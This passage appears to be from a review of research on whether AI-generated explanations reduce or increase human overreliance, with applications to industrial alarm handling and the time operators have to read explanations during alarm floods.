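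*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) reports five tests of generated explanations, one of which used a placebo. Two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, wrote the explanations and then, in separate runs, made all 2,730 judgments across the five tests. The results therefore show how much the explanations helped a language model that had the same data. They are only suggestive about human readers, and the tests involved no operators or time pressure.

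The tests used a model that forecasts a household's weekly electricity use from the seven previous weeks, the time of year and the number of public holidays. For each of 60 weeks, the writers received the forecast, the inputs and the Shapley values, and turned them into at most six bullet points. The judges always saw the inputs and the forecast, and in most conditions they also saw the Shapley values.

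| Judge's task | Correct without text | Correct with text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Estimate how far off the forecast was, in four bands | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| The same estimate, in the placebo test | 45.0% | 47.9% (placebo: 45.8%) |
| Predict how the forecast would change if its main inputs changed | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate the error after studying five worked examples, with or without text | 36.4% | 40.5% |
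| Accept a forecast made from genuine inputs as reliable | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Flag a forecast made from corrupted inputs as unreliable | 30.0% | 15.0% |

None of the differences in the first four rows was statistically significant. Several favoured the text, and with 60 weeks of data the tests could not rule out a modest benefit.

The findings on confidence are less clear than Lukassen and colleagues suggest in their abstract, where they write that explanations inflated the judges' confidence and that the presence of text, not its content, was responsible. In the first task, average confidence on a five-point scale was 3.33 when judges saw only the inputs and forecast, 3.81 when they also saw the Shapley values and the model's overall error statistics, and 3.92 when the text was added. Most of that rise came from the tables of numbers, and the further gain from the text was not significant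 (p = .62).

The placebo test gives the claim more support. Judges saw no text, the right text, or a placebo text written about a different week, and their average confidence was 3.81, 3.95 and 3.90, respectively. The right text raised confidence significantly (p = .002), while the placebo just missed the usual threshold (p = .051). Average confidence rose nearly two thirds as much with the placebo as with the right text. The difference between the two texts was not significant (p = .12), but the test doesn't establish that content made no difference.

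Lukassen and colleagues also cite Shymanski and colleagues (2025), whose human participants found placebic explanations as satisfying as ones they could act on. But satisfaction with an explanation doesn't show that an operator would follow a wrong recommendation in a control room.

The last two rows of the table come from the test that matters most for alarms. The researchers corrupted the past consumption figures, making cold weeks look low and warm weeks look high, and reran the forecasting model. The model based its forecasts on the false figures, so they no longer described the household. Judges without an explanation flagged 30% of these forecasts as unreliable, and judges with one flagged 15% (p = .0003).

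The judges were more likely to accept both genuine and corrupted forecasts when they came with text. They rated 98% of the genuine cases reliable instead of 95%, and 85% of the corrupted ones instead of 70%. Most of the change came from DeepSeek-R1, which flagged 55% of corrupted cases without text and 29% with it. GPT-4o flagged only 5% without text and 1% with it. The finding therefore depends largely on one language model, but it is the only effect on accuracy in the study that is clearly different from zero.

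Serious faults can produce readings unlike anything in the data a diagnostic model was trained on. The model will still return a most likely cause, and a language model can then explain it. In this experiment, neither writer was asked to look for strange inputs, and the explanations presented the misleading Shapley values as if they made sense. Prompting for such a check might produce better explanations, but Lukassen and colleagues did not try it.

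### Earlier explanations without generated prose

Researchers saw the same pattern with simpler explanations, before language models were writing them. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) describes experiments where online workers judged whether beer and book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law-school admission test. The explanations were mostly highlighted phrases, but for the logic questions a person wrote one or two sentences. On the beer reviews, people were right 89% of the time when they saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation.

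For beer reviews and logic questions, explanations helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong. But for book reviews, an explanation raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong, possibly because most people working alone could already spot the AI's mistakes on those reviews. If so, explanations are dangerous mainly when the AI makes errors that the reader couldn't have caught unaided.

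Alufaisan and Marusich (2020), in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, found that any AI prediction tended to make people more accurate, but they found no conclusive evidence that adding an explanation helped further. Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, combined 11 comparisons between advice with explanations and advice alone. The average effect favoured explanations by 0.07 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.30). They estimated that a new study could find anything from a moderate harm to a fairly large benefit.

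A larger analysis, Haag's *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026), has since moved the average slightly in favour of explanations. It drew on 27 articles, with 7,706 participants for this comparison. Studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger gains, so the true gain may be even smaller. These averages don't support the claim that explanations usually make decisions worse. They fit the critics' account only if gains when the advice is right offset losses when it is wrong.

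### Reasons that did not produce the recommendation

An explanation is faithful if the reasons it gives are the ones that produced the recommendation. A true explanation can still be unfaithful. For example, "Pump pressure is steady" may accurately describe the plant even if the classifier gave pump pressure no weight.

Operators mainly want to know about the plant, but how the software reached its answer matters when they try to catch an error. An unfaithful explanation can hide the input that caused the error. Suppose a drifting temperature sensor led the classifier to its diagnosis, but the text mentions only coolant flow and pump pressure. An operator can check both, find them correct and accept the diagnosis without ever looking at the sensor. In the vehicle task, by contrast, a missing storm symbol revealed the Recommender's mistake because the graph showed what had gone into the calculation.

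Kim and colleagues point out that language models' explanations typically offer evidence that an answer is correct, and need not reflect how the model arrived at it. Steyvers and colleagues suspect that once a model has stated an answer, the text that follows tends to support it.

Examples published by Marusich and colleagues show that a model's reasons can change while its answer stays the same. In one, GPT-4o predicted that a 28-year-old manager earned more than $108,000 a year although she worked only 28 hours a week. The neutral explanation was that bonuses and stock options could make up for the short hours. The persuasive one was that she might have a high hourly wage, and the propaganda version was that the hours were a strategic choice. The prediction was the same in all three styles, as it was in 56 of the 58 income cases. Each explanation made her short hours seem consistent with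 the prediction, though they counted against it, and a reader cannot tell which of these reasons, if any, contributed to the prediction.

In a safer design, a separate model produces the diagnosis and attribution scores, and the language model puts the scores into words. The language model can still make mistakes in the writing. *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI*, an October 2025 workshop paper by Feustel, Rach and colleagues, reports a study in which nine AI experts and 11 lay people rated explanations of loan decisions and diabetes risk. Some explanations came from fixed templates. A language model wrote the others from the same information, with instructions not to add anything.

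For explanations of Shapley values, the experts rated the templates 4.55 out of 5 for factual correctness and the generated text 2.35. One cause was that the researchers had reversed the direction of a chart to make it easier to read. The prompt described the reversal, but the language model sometimes followed the usual convention and got the sign of a factor's influence wrong. In an alarm explanation, an error like this could make evidence against a blocked strainer look like evidence for one.

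Generated text did much better when it only had to restate written background knowledge, where experts rated it about as correct as the templates. Lay raters did not see the overall difference that the experts saw. Feustel and colleagues state in their abstract that lay people found the generated text more accurate, but the difference (3.79 versus 3.59) was not significant (p = .42). Both groups generally preferred the generated text. The study measured ratings, not decisions. It was also small, and the experts agreed poorly about factual correctness, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

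Faithful text can also mislead. In the test with corrupted inputs, Lukassen and colleagues designed the explanations to describe the forecasting model's Shapley values accurately, and the judges still became worse at noticing that something was wrong. At Milford Haven, a faithful account of the control system's data would have described a shut valve as open.

### When more reliance is a gain

Defenders of explanations can answer much of this by pointing out that if the AI is usually right, people who follow it more often will usually be better off, even if they also follow more of its mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that explanations raised agreement with the AI by 11.0 percentage points when it was right and by 4.6 when it was wrong. At the rates they measured, explanations from an AI that is right 80% of the time would raise a person's accuracy from 58% to 66%.

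Whether the trade is worth making depends on how often the AI is right and on what each kind of error costs. Let *p* again be the share of recommendations that are right, and let following a wrong recommendation cost *k* times as much as rejecting a right one. Explanations reduce the total cost of errors when

*p* × (rise in reliance on right advice) > *k* × (1 − *p*) × (rise in reliance on wrong advice).

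Solving this for *p* gives the accuracy the AI needs. The middle column below uses the rates from Kim and colleagues. The last column assumes reliance rises equally on right and wrong advice, which is closer to what Marusich and colleagues saw.

| Cost of following wrong advice (*k*) | AI accuracy needed, rates from Kim and colleagues | AI accuracy needed, equal rises |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 29% | 50% |
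| 5 | 68% | 83% |
| 10 | 81% | 91% |
| 20 | 89% | 95% |
| 100 | 98% | 99% |

If following a wrong recommendation does as much harm as rejecting a correct one, almost any usable aid is accurate enough, and the critics' case is weak. The exception is when explanations mainly affect how operators respond to wrong advice, as in the invented 100-decision example, where the AI had to be right 84% of the time. If following a wrong recommendation does ten or twenty times as much harm as rejecting a correct one, the aid has to be very accurate.

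The middle column is probably too favourable to explanations. Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people get wrong, so participants already agreed with 78% of the wrong answers before seeing any explanation, which left little room for a further rise. But *k* can be less than 1. Rejecting correct advice to shut down a unit, for example, may do far more damage than shutting it down needlessly, and explanations would then do more good than harm even with a much less accurate aid.

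The AI's accuracy also strongly affected whether explanations helped or hurt in *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023), a study of factory-style inspection. People looked for faults with an AI that either explained its output or did not. Explanations made them faster but did not reduce errors overall when the analysis gave each level of AI accuracy equal weight.

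An aid's average accuracy can also hide poor performance on unfamiliar faults. Suppose an aid handles 1,000 alarms and is right about 891 of 900 familiar faults (99%) and 59 of 100 unfamiliar ones (59%), or 95% overall. If reliance rises equally on right and wrong advice and *k* is 10, the aid needs to be right 91% of the time for its explanations to help on balance. It meets that threshold overall but falls well short on unfamiliar faults, where explanations would do harm. The plant would gain more by showing explanations only for familiar faults, but the software would then have to recognise an unfamiliar fault before the language model wrote a convincing explanation of it.

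## The case that the effect depends on the cost of checking

An operator who receives a diagnosis can accept it, check it, or ignore it and diagnose the fault from scratch. Accepting it takes almost no effort, so people who hold this view expect operators to do so unless checking is easy or a mistake would have serious consequences. They think an explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking the diagnosis easier than solving the problem alone, and that most explanations in earlier experiments did not.

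### Five studies with mazes

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested this idea on 731 online workers who solved mazes. Each maze had four exits, only one of which connected to the start. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot tests. Some participants saw only the suggestion, and others also saw the AI's path. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it carefully could find the error. The studies did not involve operators, generated text or deliberate time pressure.

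| Study | What the researchers varied | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (340 people) | Highlighted path or suggestion alone, in three sizes of maze | The path reduced overreliance in the largest mazes (50 × 50 squares), with no clear effect in the small (10 × 10) or medium (25 × 25) ones |
| 2 (340, half from study 1) | Highlighted path or written directions | Overreliance was lower with highlights in medium and large mazes |
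| 3 (286, mostly from studies 1 and 2) | How obvious the path made an error | Nobody followed wrong advice when the path turned blue after crossing a wall |
| 4 (114) | A bonus of 1 cent or 50 cents per correct maze | Overreliance was lower with the larger bonus |
| 5 (76) | How much pay people would give up for an explanation | People gave up more for explanations of harder mazes, and more for highlights than for directions |

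In the largest mazes, the odds of following a wrong suggestion were nearly six times as high without the path as with it (95% interval roughly 2 to 16), if the published estimates are log-odds, as they appear to be. Vasconcelos and colleagues had also predicted a benefit in the medium mazes but did not find one.

Study 2 is the most relevant to generated text. The written directions ("left, up, right" and so on) contained the same information as the highlights, but participants had to trace each step onto the maze themselves. Overreliance was about the same with written directions as with no explanation, so putting the path into words removed the benefit of highlighting it. However, a long list of turns is much harder to follow than a sentence about coolant flow, so the result may not carry over to alarm explanations.

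The perfect score in study 3 is weaker evidence than it looks, because only 15 people saw the path that turned blue, and each of them saw about three wrong suggestions. The software also had to detect that the path had crossed a wall before it could change the colour. A diagnostic tool that could detect its own error in this way should withdraw the recommendation instead of marking it.

Before turning to mazes, Vasconcelos and colleagues tried the idea on questions about Wikipedia passages, with the answer highlighted in the text. The effects looked small and they stopped early. They concluded that even their five-paragraph passages were too easy, since many participants reported skimming them. That may be right, but the idea failed on a reading task before it succeeded on a puzzle, and an operator's work with generated text is more like the reading task.

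### Explanations that let people verify an answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) makes a similar argument about a wider range of tasks. A person and an AI achieve complementary performance when they do better together than either would alone. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation contributes to this only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's recommendation.

A maze is hard to solve, but a path drawn through it is easy to check. Similarly, if an AI answers "Ulm" to a question about Einstein's birthplace and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia, the reader can check the answer at a glance. Most tasks in explanation research don't allow such a quick check. If an AI calls a film review positive and highlights the praise in the opening lines, the reader can see what influenced the AI but must read the whole review to check its answer, because the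 reviewer may have gone on to hate the film.

Fok and Weld listed 29 tests of explanations from earlier papers. They judged that the explanations in 24 of them did not let people verify the recommendation. Of these 24 tests, 21 showed no complementary performance, and three were ambiguous because people did as well with the recommendation and a confidence score, without the explanation. They judged that the explanations in the other five tests did allow verification, and all five showed complementary performance. However, Fok and Weld made these judgments after the results were public, so the pattern supports their theory less than a prediction made in advance would.

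They also consider a harder maze problem, in which a person must find the closest of three exits. Showing a path to the recommended exit does not help much, because another exit might be closer. They expect an explanation to work only if it shows the shortest path to each exit. Diagnosis often poses the same problem. An operator could confirm every reading in the coolant explanation and still accept the wrong diagnosis, because a stuck valve with a faulty position sensor would produce much the same readings.

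An operator who catches a wrong diagnosis must still find the right one. Suppose an AI is right 10% of the time, and two people can always tell when it is right. If one is 80% accurate alone and the other 50%, they will reach only 82% and 55% with the AI's help, because they have to solve the problem themselves whenever the AI is wrong. An operator who has just rejected a diagnosis also has less time left to do this.

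### When a check pays

The trade-off can take the form of a simple rule, which is an illustration and not a finding from any experiment. Checking pays when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *w* × *t*.

Here *p* is the chance that the advice is wrong, *d* is the chance that a check would catch the error, *L* is the loss from acting on wrong advice, *t* is the number of seconds a check takes, and *w* is the loss from each second spent checking.

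Suppose *p* is 0.2, *d* is 0.8 and *L* is equivalent to 600 seconds of operator time on a quiet shift. The expected benefit of checking is then 0.2 × 0.8 × 600 = 96 seconds. In an alarm flood, time spent on one alarm delays the response to others, so each second might be four times as valuable as on a quiet shift.

| | 30-second check | 120-second check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quiet shift (*w* = 1) | Costs 30, pays | Costs 120, does not pay |
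| Alarm flood (*w* = 4) | Costs 120, does not pay | Costs 480, does not pay |

The longest check worth making falls from 96 seconds on the quiet shift to 24 seconds in the alarm flood. So even with the same explanation and advice, an operator may be right to skip a check during the flood that was worth making on the quiet shift.

An explanation that directs the operator to the right instrument shortens *t* and may raise *d*. But one that is merely fluent can lower the operator's estimate of *p*. The coolant classifier had a 28% chance of being wrong, but the operator who took fluent prose as evidence estimated it at about 11%. With the same *d* and *L*, a check on a quiet shift would be worth making if it took up to 134 seconds, but this operator would make only checks that took up to 55 seconds. Explanations could therefore help in one control room and mislead in another, depending on which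 effect is larger.

The results depend heavily on *L*, the loss from acting on wrong advice, and 600 seconds is a small loss for a refinery. If acting on wrong advice lost the equivalent of ten hours, a check of up to 24 minutes would be worthwhile even in the flood. The rule also gives every second equal weight, but if a reactor will shut down in 13 minutes, a check that finishes after that is worth very little.

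On this account, some overreliance is reasonable. An operator who skips the 30-second check during the alarm flood will follow wrong advice one time in five, and a researcher will count each case as overreliance. Fok and Weld suggest judging people by whether they had good reason to expect the AI to do better than they would, instead of by how the decision turned out. But the outcome still affects the plant, so an operator's sensible choice can be a sign of a badly designed display.

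### How much people check

If people weigh the effort of checking in this way, they should spend little time on explanations they have no reason to doubt. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) found that they do, in an online study where 283 people predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. Participants recorded their own choice, saw the AI's suggestion, and then made a final decision. The AI was right in 11 of 15 cases. Some participants saw no explanation, and the rest saw coloured highlights, a bar chart or a text showing which facts had influenced the AI. None of the participants were operators, and they had no time limit.

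Participants spent less than five seconds on the explanation in 44.8% of cases. The researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer in one explanation, and 87% of those who saw that explanation missed the instruction. It appeared in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with every participant's first choice, so there was little reason to read on. Across the study, people took about half as long to make their final decision when the AI agreed with them as when it did not.

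The cost-benefit account predicts roughly this behaviour, since advice that matches a person's own judgement is less likely to be wrong. The behaviour does not guard against cases where the operator and the software make the same mistake.

The results for text fit the theory's optimistic side less well. People took four times as long over their final decision with the text as with the suggestion alone, and when the AI disagreed with them, their odds of switching to its answer were 6.5 times as high. Among participants without experience of AI, those who read the text switched in 76.7% of cases when the AI was right and 73.3% when it was wrong, though Spillner and colleagues did not test this comparison statistically. People who spend longer on an explanation are therefore not necessarily checking it. The text listed the facts that influenced the AI, which gave participants nothing to test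 its prediction against.

*The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2021) measured checking directly. The task resembled the vehicle experiments described earlier, but participants could also pay a financial penalty to verify the aid's advice with a calculator. The displays did not use generated text. When a wrong decision would cost more money, participants verified more often and rejected more of the wrong advice, as the rule implies for a larger *L*.

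With a more transparent display, however, participants verified less. Their decisions were no more accurate, and they no longer slowed down when the risk was high. Loft and colleagues count the drop in verification as a benefit. It may be one, if the display replaced some of the work people would have done with the calculator and so gave them similar accuracy for less effort. But easier checking should also have led them to check more thoroughly and catch more errors, and there was no overall gain in accuracy to suggest that it did. Some participants may have felt that a display that gave so many reasons needed no further checking.

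People do not always respond to risk, either. Tatasciore and colleagues used a similar financial incentive when they let students choose between a simpler and a fuller display. The students asked for the fuller display in 40% of high-risk missions and 37% of low-risk ones, a difference that was not significant.

### Two kinds of difficulty

Explanations helped with the hardest mazes, but Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) found nearly the reverse in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*. Their 200 online participants read short biographies and chose each person's profession from five options, such as surgeon or physician. An AI suggested an answer, and for about half the participants it also highlighted the words that had most influenced its suggestion. The AI did not write explanations in prose, and participants faced no time pressure.

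Zhang and colleagues measured difficulty by how much people disagreed when they had no AI. If everyone chose the same profession, the score was 0, and if people were guessing at random, it was 1. A biography on which 60% agreed scored 0.5. On the 14 biographies that the AI got wrong, overreliance rose steeply with difficulty. People who saw highlights followed wrong suggestions less often than people who did not on the easiest biographies, but this advantage shrank as the biographies got harder, and on the hardest ones it disappeared or slightly reversed.

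The evidence for this pattern is moderate. The interaction between explanations and difficulty was significant for agreement with the AI (p = .039) but not for accuracy (p = .118). When Zhang and colleagues grouped the biographies into easy, medium and hard, they found no significant difference between the two conditions in any group.

The two results are compatible because the tasks were hard in different ways. A large maze takes a lot of effort to solve, but it has one right answer, and a drawn path makes that answer easy to check. An ambiguous biography takes no longer to read than a clear one, but the reader can't tell which of two professions fits better, and highlighted words don't settle the question.

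Alarms can be hard to diagnose because there are many readings to sort through or because the readings are ambiguous. A fault that sets off 40 alarms may have an obvious cause once the readings are in order, so an explanation that orders them could save operators a lot of work. Telling a blocked strainer from a stuck valve is hard because the same readings can fit both, much as an ambiguous biography can fit more than one answer, and a longer explanation of those readings would not help.

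This distinction also shows a weakness of the third position, which can explain almost any result after the fact. If an explanation fails, one can say that the task was too easy, the explanation too complicated or the answer impossible to verify. Vasconcelos and colleagues explain the disappointing results in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* this way, suggesting that judging reviews was too easy and that the explanations of the logic questions were too hard to follow. Both suggestions are plausible, but a fair test would measure how long people take to check an explanation and to solve the problem alone, then use those times to predict their reliance before measuring it.

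### Pointers to evidence

The clearest practical prediction concerns what an explanation should contain. Prose that argues for a diagnosis may raise confidence without making the diagnosis easier to check. A pointer to the reading that would show the diagnosis to be wrong should do the opposite. For the coolant alarm, it might look like this:

> The coolant strainer is probably blocked. Check the pressure drop across it on PDI-206, which is now 0.9 bar and normally 0.2. If the drop is normal, suspect the coolant valve.

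If PDI-206 is on the same screen, the check might take five seconds. Even at the flood rate, that would be a loss of only 20, against a benefit of 96 if the check catches four errors in five. The pointer also distinguishes between the two faults, which the original paragraph does not.

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) draws a related distinction between wording that suggests evidence exists, such as "Plant records indicate a blockage," and material that a reader can inspect, such as a link to the pressure trend. Asking the assistant whether it is sure adds little, because the answer comes from the same system that made the claim.

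*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) offers the most direct comparison of generated explanations with source evidence, although its task was not alarm response. People checked AI-generated answers about documents, and some of the answers contained known errors. They had the full document, passages that a search tool had retrieved from it, or a language model's explanation of whether the document supported the answer. With the retrieved passages, people reached about the same quality as with the full document, but faster. With the explanations they were also quick, but they relied too much on the AI and were less accurate, and long answers seemed to make this worse.

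Kim and colleagues likewise found that people relied less on a language model's wrong answers and more on its right ones when the answers included sources. They caution that junk sources and broken links would presumably not help.

Pointers can also make people more likely to accept an answer. In *HoT* (2025), a language model highlighted the facts in its answer and the matching facts in the question. People checked the answers in nearly 25% less time, but they also became more inclined to believe that an answer was right. The time saved is not worth it if people miss more errors as a result.

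Helena Vasconcelos acknowledged in Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) that developers have few ways to produce explanations that are much less work to check than doing the task itself. In a plant, this is difficult partly because of the instruments. Pointing an operator to a reading helps only if the reading is independent of whatever misled the software. At Milford Haven, a link to the outlet valve's reported position would not have helped.

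## Is there time to read during an alarm flood?

An average adult would take about 50 seconds to read a 200-word explanation of an alarm. This is based on Brysbaert (2019), *How many words do we read per minute?*, who combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults read English non-fiction silently at 238 words a minute. Most adults read between 175 and 300 words a minute, so they would need 40 to 69 seconds, and people reading English as a second language tend to be slower. Scanning for a particular word is much faster, but an operator who scans may find the name of the failed pump and miss the reasons for suspecting it.

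Whether an operator can spare 50 seconds depends on how fast alarms arrive and how long each one takes to handle. Researchers have measured both in simulated control rooms, often with working operators and under time pressure. Their experiments compared alarm rates and displays, but none tested generated text. The results can show how much time operators would have to read an explanation, but not whether it would help them.

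### Ten, twenty and thirty alarms in ten minutes

The Center for Operator Performance, a consortium of plant companies and automation vendors, commissioned Louisiana State University (LSU) to find out how many alarms an operator can handle. The first study, *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards* (Uhack, 2010), put 39 volunteers in charge of a simulated liquid pipeline. Each completed ten scenarios, five on each of two displays. The chronological display listed alarms in order of arrival and showed their priority by colour, while the categorical display grouped them by priority. Uhack measured how long participants took to acknowledge each alarm, how long they took to respond to it, and whether the response was right.

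The second study, *Performance of control room operators in alarm management* (Buddaraju, 2011), tested 25 working pipeline and refinery operators at higher alarm rates and for longer. The table draws on both theses and on *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?*, an article about the two studies in the trade magazine Chemical Processing.

| | First study | Second study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 39, students | 25 working operators |
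| Length of each run | 10 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Alarms per 10 minutes | 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 | 15, 20, 25, 30 |
| High-priority alarms | One in three | One in twenty |
| Where responses slowed | Between 10 and 20 | Between 25 and 30 |
| Effect of grouping by priority | Faster responses at 20 | Slightly faster on average, not significant |

The students responded about as quickly to ten alarms in ten minutes as to one. At 20 alarms in ten minutes, their performance dropped severely. They still responded to the more urgent alarms sooner, but did so by neglecting the low-priority ones. *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards* (2015), a journal paper on the same question, recommends no more than one alarm a minute and a categorical display. That limit is cautious, because the experiment tested no rate between 10 and 20 alarms in ten minutes, and performance could have dropped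 anywhere in that range.

The working operators took an average of 19 seconds per alarm at the lowest rate and almost 26 at the highest. At 30 alarms in ten minutes, a new one arrived every 20 seconds, and a queue began to form. If each alarm needed 26 seconds of work, an operator would finish about 23 of the 30 and add seven to the queue every ten minutes. But the averages may include the time an alarm spent waiting, in which case the work itself took less. Like the students, the operators kept up with the important alarms by spending less time on the low-priority ones.

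Part of the difference between the studies comes from who took part. The working operators also completed two of the students' conditions, and at ten alarms in ten minutes the two groups performed about equally well. At 20 alarms, the operators were about twice as fast. Experience made little difference until the simulation became busy, so results from students could be a fair guide to how operators perform in a quiet control room but a poor guide to how they perform during a flood.

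The operators also saw fewer high-priority alarms, with one or two at 30 alarms in ten minutes, compared with the students' three or four at only ten. This may be why grouping by priority helped the operators less, although 80% of them preferred it. A third LSU study, *Effect of different alarm interfaces on controller response* (Datta, 2014), gave 31 participants one of three displays at 10 or 20 alarms in ten minutes. Those with a revised categorical display were fastest and most accurate. The size of the advantage is uncertain because only about ten people used each display, but the result suggests that a better arrangement of alarms can help without an added paragraph of explanation.

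Chemical Processing concludes that experienced operators could probably handle higher alarm rates than the industry recommends. But participants in the simulations had little to do except answer alarms. In a plant, an operator also talks to field crews, adjusts controls and watches the parts of the process that are still running, so the LSU figures are closer to an upper limit than to a working rate.

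### A paragraph for every alarm

The table uses these rates to estimate how much operators have time to read. Its first row uses the average rate for normal operation from a survey of 37 consoles, and its last row uses the average flood rate from an experiment with operators at the energy company Sasol. All reading times assume 238 words a minute.

| Alarms in 10 minutes | Time per alarm | Words readable in that time | Time to read 200 words about every alarm |
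| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.3 | 261 s | 1,035 | 2 min |
| 10 | 60 s | 238 | 8 min |
| 20 | 30 s | 119 | 17 min |
| 30 | 20 s | 79 | 25 min |
| 110 | 5.5 s | 22 | 92 min |

In normal operation, an operator has time to read a paragraph about every alarm. If ten alarms arrive in ten minutes, reading would leave ten seconds per alarm for everything else, and if 20 arrive, reading alone would take more than the ten minutes.

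Operators have less time to read than the table suggests, because they also need time to act. At 15 alarms in ten minutes, one arrives every 40 seconds, and the LSU operators took 19 seconds to respond. That leaves 21 seconds, enough to read about 83 words if they do nothing else. The full coolant explanation, with its recommendation, would just fit at around 75 words. The 31-word pointer to the pressure drop across the strainer would take about eight seconds to read, plus the time to look at the reading.

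An explanation could also save the operator time by doing some of the work, but only on a problem that would otherwise take much longer to solve. If it takes 50 seconds to read, it can't save time on an alarm that the operator would have dealt with in 19. Most of the alarms in the second LSU study were low priority, and they probably weren't problems that take long to solve.

At the highest rate in the table, an operator has 5.5 seconds per alarm, which may be enough to recognise a short, familiar message. In *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, Stanton, Harrison and colleagues had 45 people who were not operators sort alarm messages into targets and non-targets while also comparing rotated shapes. A message arrived every one, four or eight seconds, and 2%, 6% or 10% of the messages were targets. People detected targets equally well at four and eight seconds but did worse at one second.

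The proportion of targets made no significant difference. Stanton and colleagues took this as a sign that the speed of arrival mattered more than the amount of irrelevant material, but with five people in each of the nine groups, they could have missed a modest effect. Participants also only had to match one message at a time against a list. The study shows that people can classify about 150 short messages in ten minutes, but an operator looking for the underlying fault also has to remember and compare the messages.

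### Why operators stopped reading the lists

Nuclear operators stopped using even one-line messages when there were too many. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Effects of Alarm Display, Processing, and Availability on Crew Performance* (2000) describes an experiment with six two-person crews from the Loviisa nuclear power station in Finland. In a full control-room simulator in Norway, each crew went through 16 scenarios, two with each of eight alarm-system designs. The scenarios included leaks, a turbine that ran too fast and a broken steam generator tube.

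The designs combined three types of display with different ways of reducing the number of alarms. One display showed about 1,400 alarms as tiles in fixed positions across eight screens. Another showed only the most important alarms as tiles and put the rest in message lists. The third combined message lists with alarm symbols on diagrams of the plant. Some designs showed every alarm. Others filtered out nuisance alarms, which cut the total to about half, or both nuisance and redundant alarms, which cut it to about a quarter. The filtered alarms either went to a separate low-priority list or stayed hidden until an operator asked for them.

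An expert scored the crews' actions against a plan of the best response, and the simulator recorded what happened to the plant. The researchers also measured workload with the NASA-TLX and paused each scenario three times to ask the operators about the state of the plant. All the crews found the faults and handled them effectively. The eight designs made little difference to the scores, and when a design did matter, its effect usually depended on the scenario's complexity.

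The researchers attributed this to good design and to operators switching between sources of information. They rejected the idea that the scenarios were too easy or the measures too crude. Still, an experiment with six crews could easily miss differences that would matter in a plant.

Each message took up one line and included the time, the component, the parameter, its current value and its limit. Operators said they valued the messages because they could use them to work out the order of events. But when many alarms arrived, they found the lists slow to read, disliked scrolling through them and went back to the tiles or the plant diagrams. One operator looked only at the tiles in scenarios with many alarms.

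Operators also wanted different information at different times. Early in a disturbance, they wanted to see which alarms were active and where, and the tiles showed this best. Later, when they were working out how the disturbance had started, they found the detailed messages more useful. A generated explanation provides this second kind of information, but software can produce it as soon as the first alarms arrive, when operators may have the least use for it.

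Earlier findings reviewed in the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's report are mostly similar. Kragt (1984) tested 24 chemical-plant trainees and found that they did worse when alarms appeared one after another as text than when they could see them side by side. The gap widened as the number of alarms grew. Kragt suggested that the trainees had trouble recognising patterns in the sequence.

The exception is a 1989 experiment in which 12 pilots dealt with malfunctions in a simulated fighter aircraft. They performed better with complete warning messages than with abbreviated ones, and adding a picture of the switch to press did not help further. So text can be a good way to warn somebody under pressure. A clear sentence about one malfunction may even be faster to use than a code, because the pilot does not have to decipher it. The difficulty in the nuclear control room was the number of messages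 operators had to attend to at once.

### Looking at one part of the plant at a time

If operators can't read everything, a display could help them choose where to look. The Abnormal Situation Management (ASM) Consortium, an industry research group, tested this idea at Sasol's synthetic fuels site in Secunda, South Africa. Chemical Processing's *Plant Assesses Alarm Displays* reports that 45 working operators from four plants each faced six simulated floods lasting eight to ten minutes. The floods averaged 110 alarms per ten minutes, and the largest had 316 alarms in total. Many were repeats, so the average flood contained only about 30 different alarms.

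The consortium compared three displays. The traditional one listed alarms in order of arrival. The second had a row of panels above the list, one for each major equipment area, with the newest alarms at the top of each panel. The third also had a panel for each area but laid out the alarms along a timeline, with the newest on the right. In all three, an operator could narrow the list to a single area.

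Participants had to say which unit and piece of equipment had a problem, which alarms pointed to it and what was wrong. A generated explanation is supposed to do similar work for them. In a two-hour training session, they learned to choose one equipment area, look for a pattern in its alarms, record a response and then acknowledge the alarms together.

Operators who followed this strategy more closely scored higher, and the benefit was larger with the timeline than with the traditional list. This was a correlation, so it may partly mean that better operators were more willing to use the strategy. The article doesn't give the number of faults operators identified with each display.

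*Addressing alarm flood situations in the process industries* (Laberge, Bullemer and colleagues, 2014) compared the traditional list with the timeline, called the alarm tracker, using 24 certified operators. When operators used the tracker with the trained strategy, they responded to more of the underlying process events and gave fewer false responses than with the list. Because the improvement came from the display and the strategy together, it does not show that installing the display alone would help.

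Despite the training, many of the Sasol operators went back to their old habits and used all three displays as a single long list. Some believed they were doing better that way because they noticed fewer alarms and did not realise how much they were missing. Generated text may mislead operators in a similar way if a short explanation of one fault makes them feel that a flood is under control when they have missed a second fault. Operators' own impressions are therefore a poor test of whether the text is helping.

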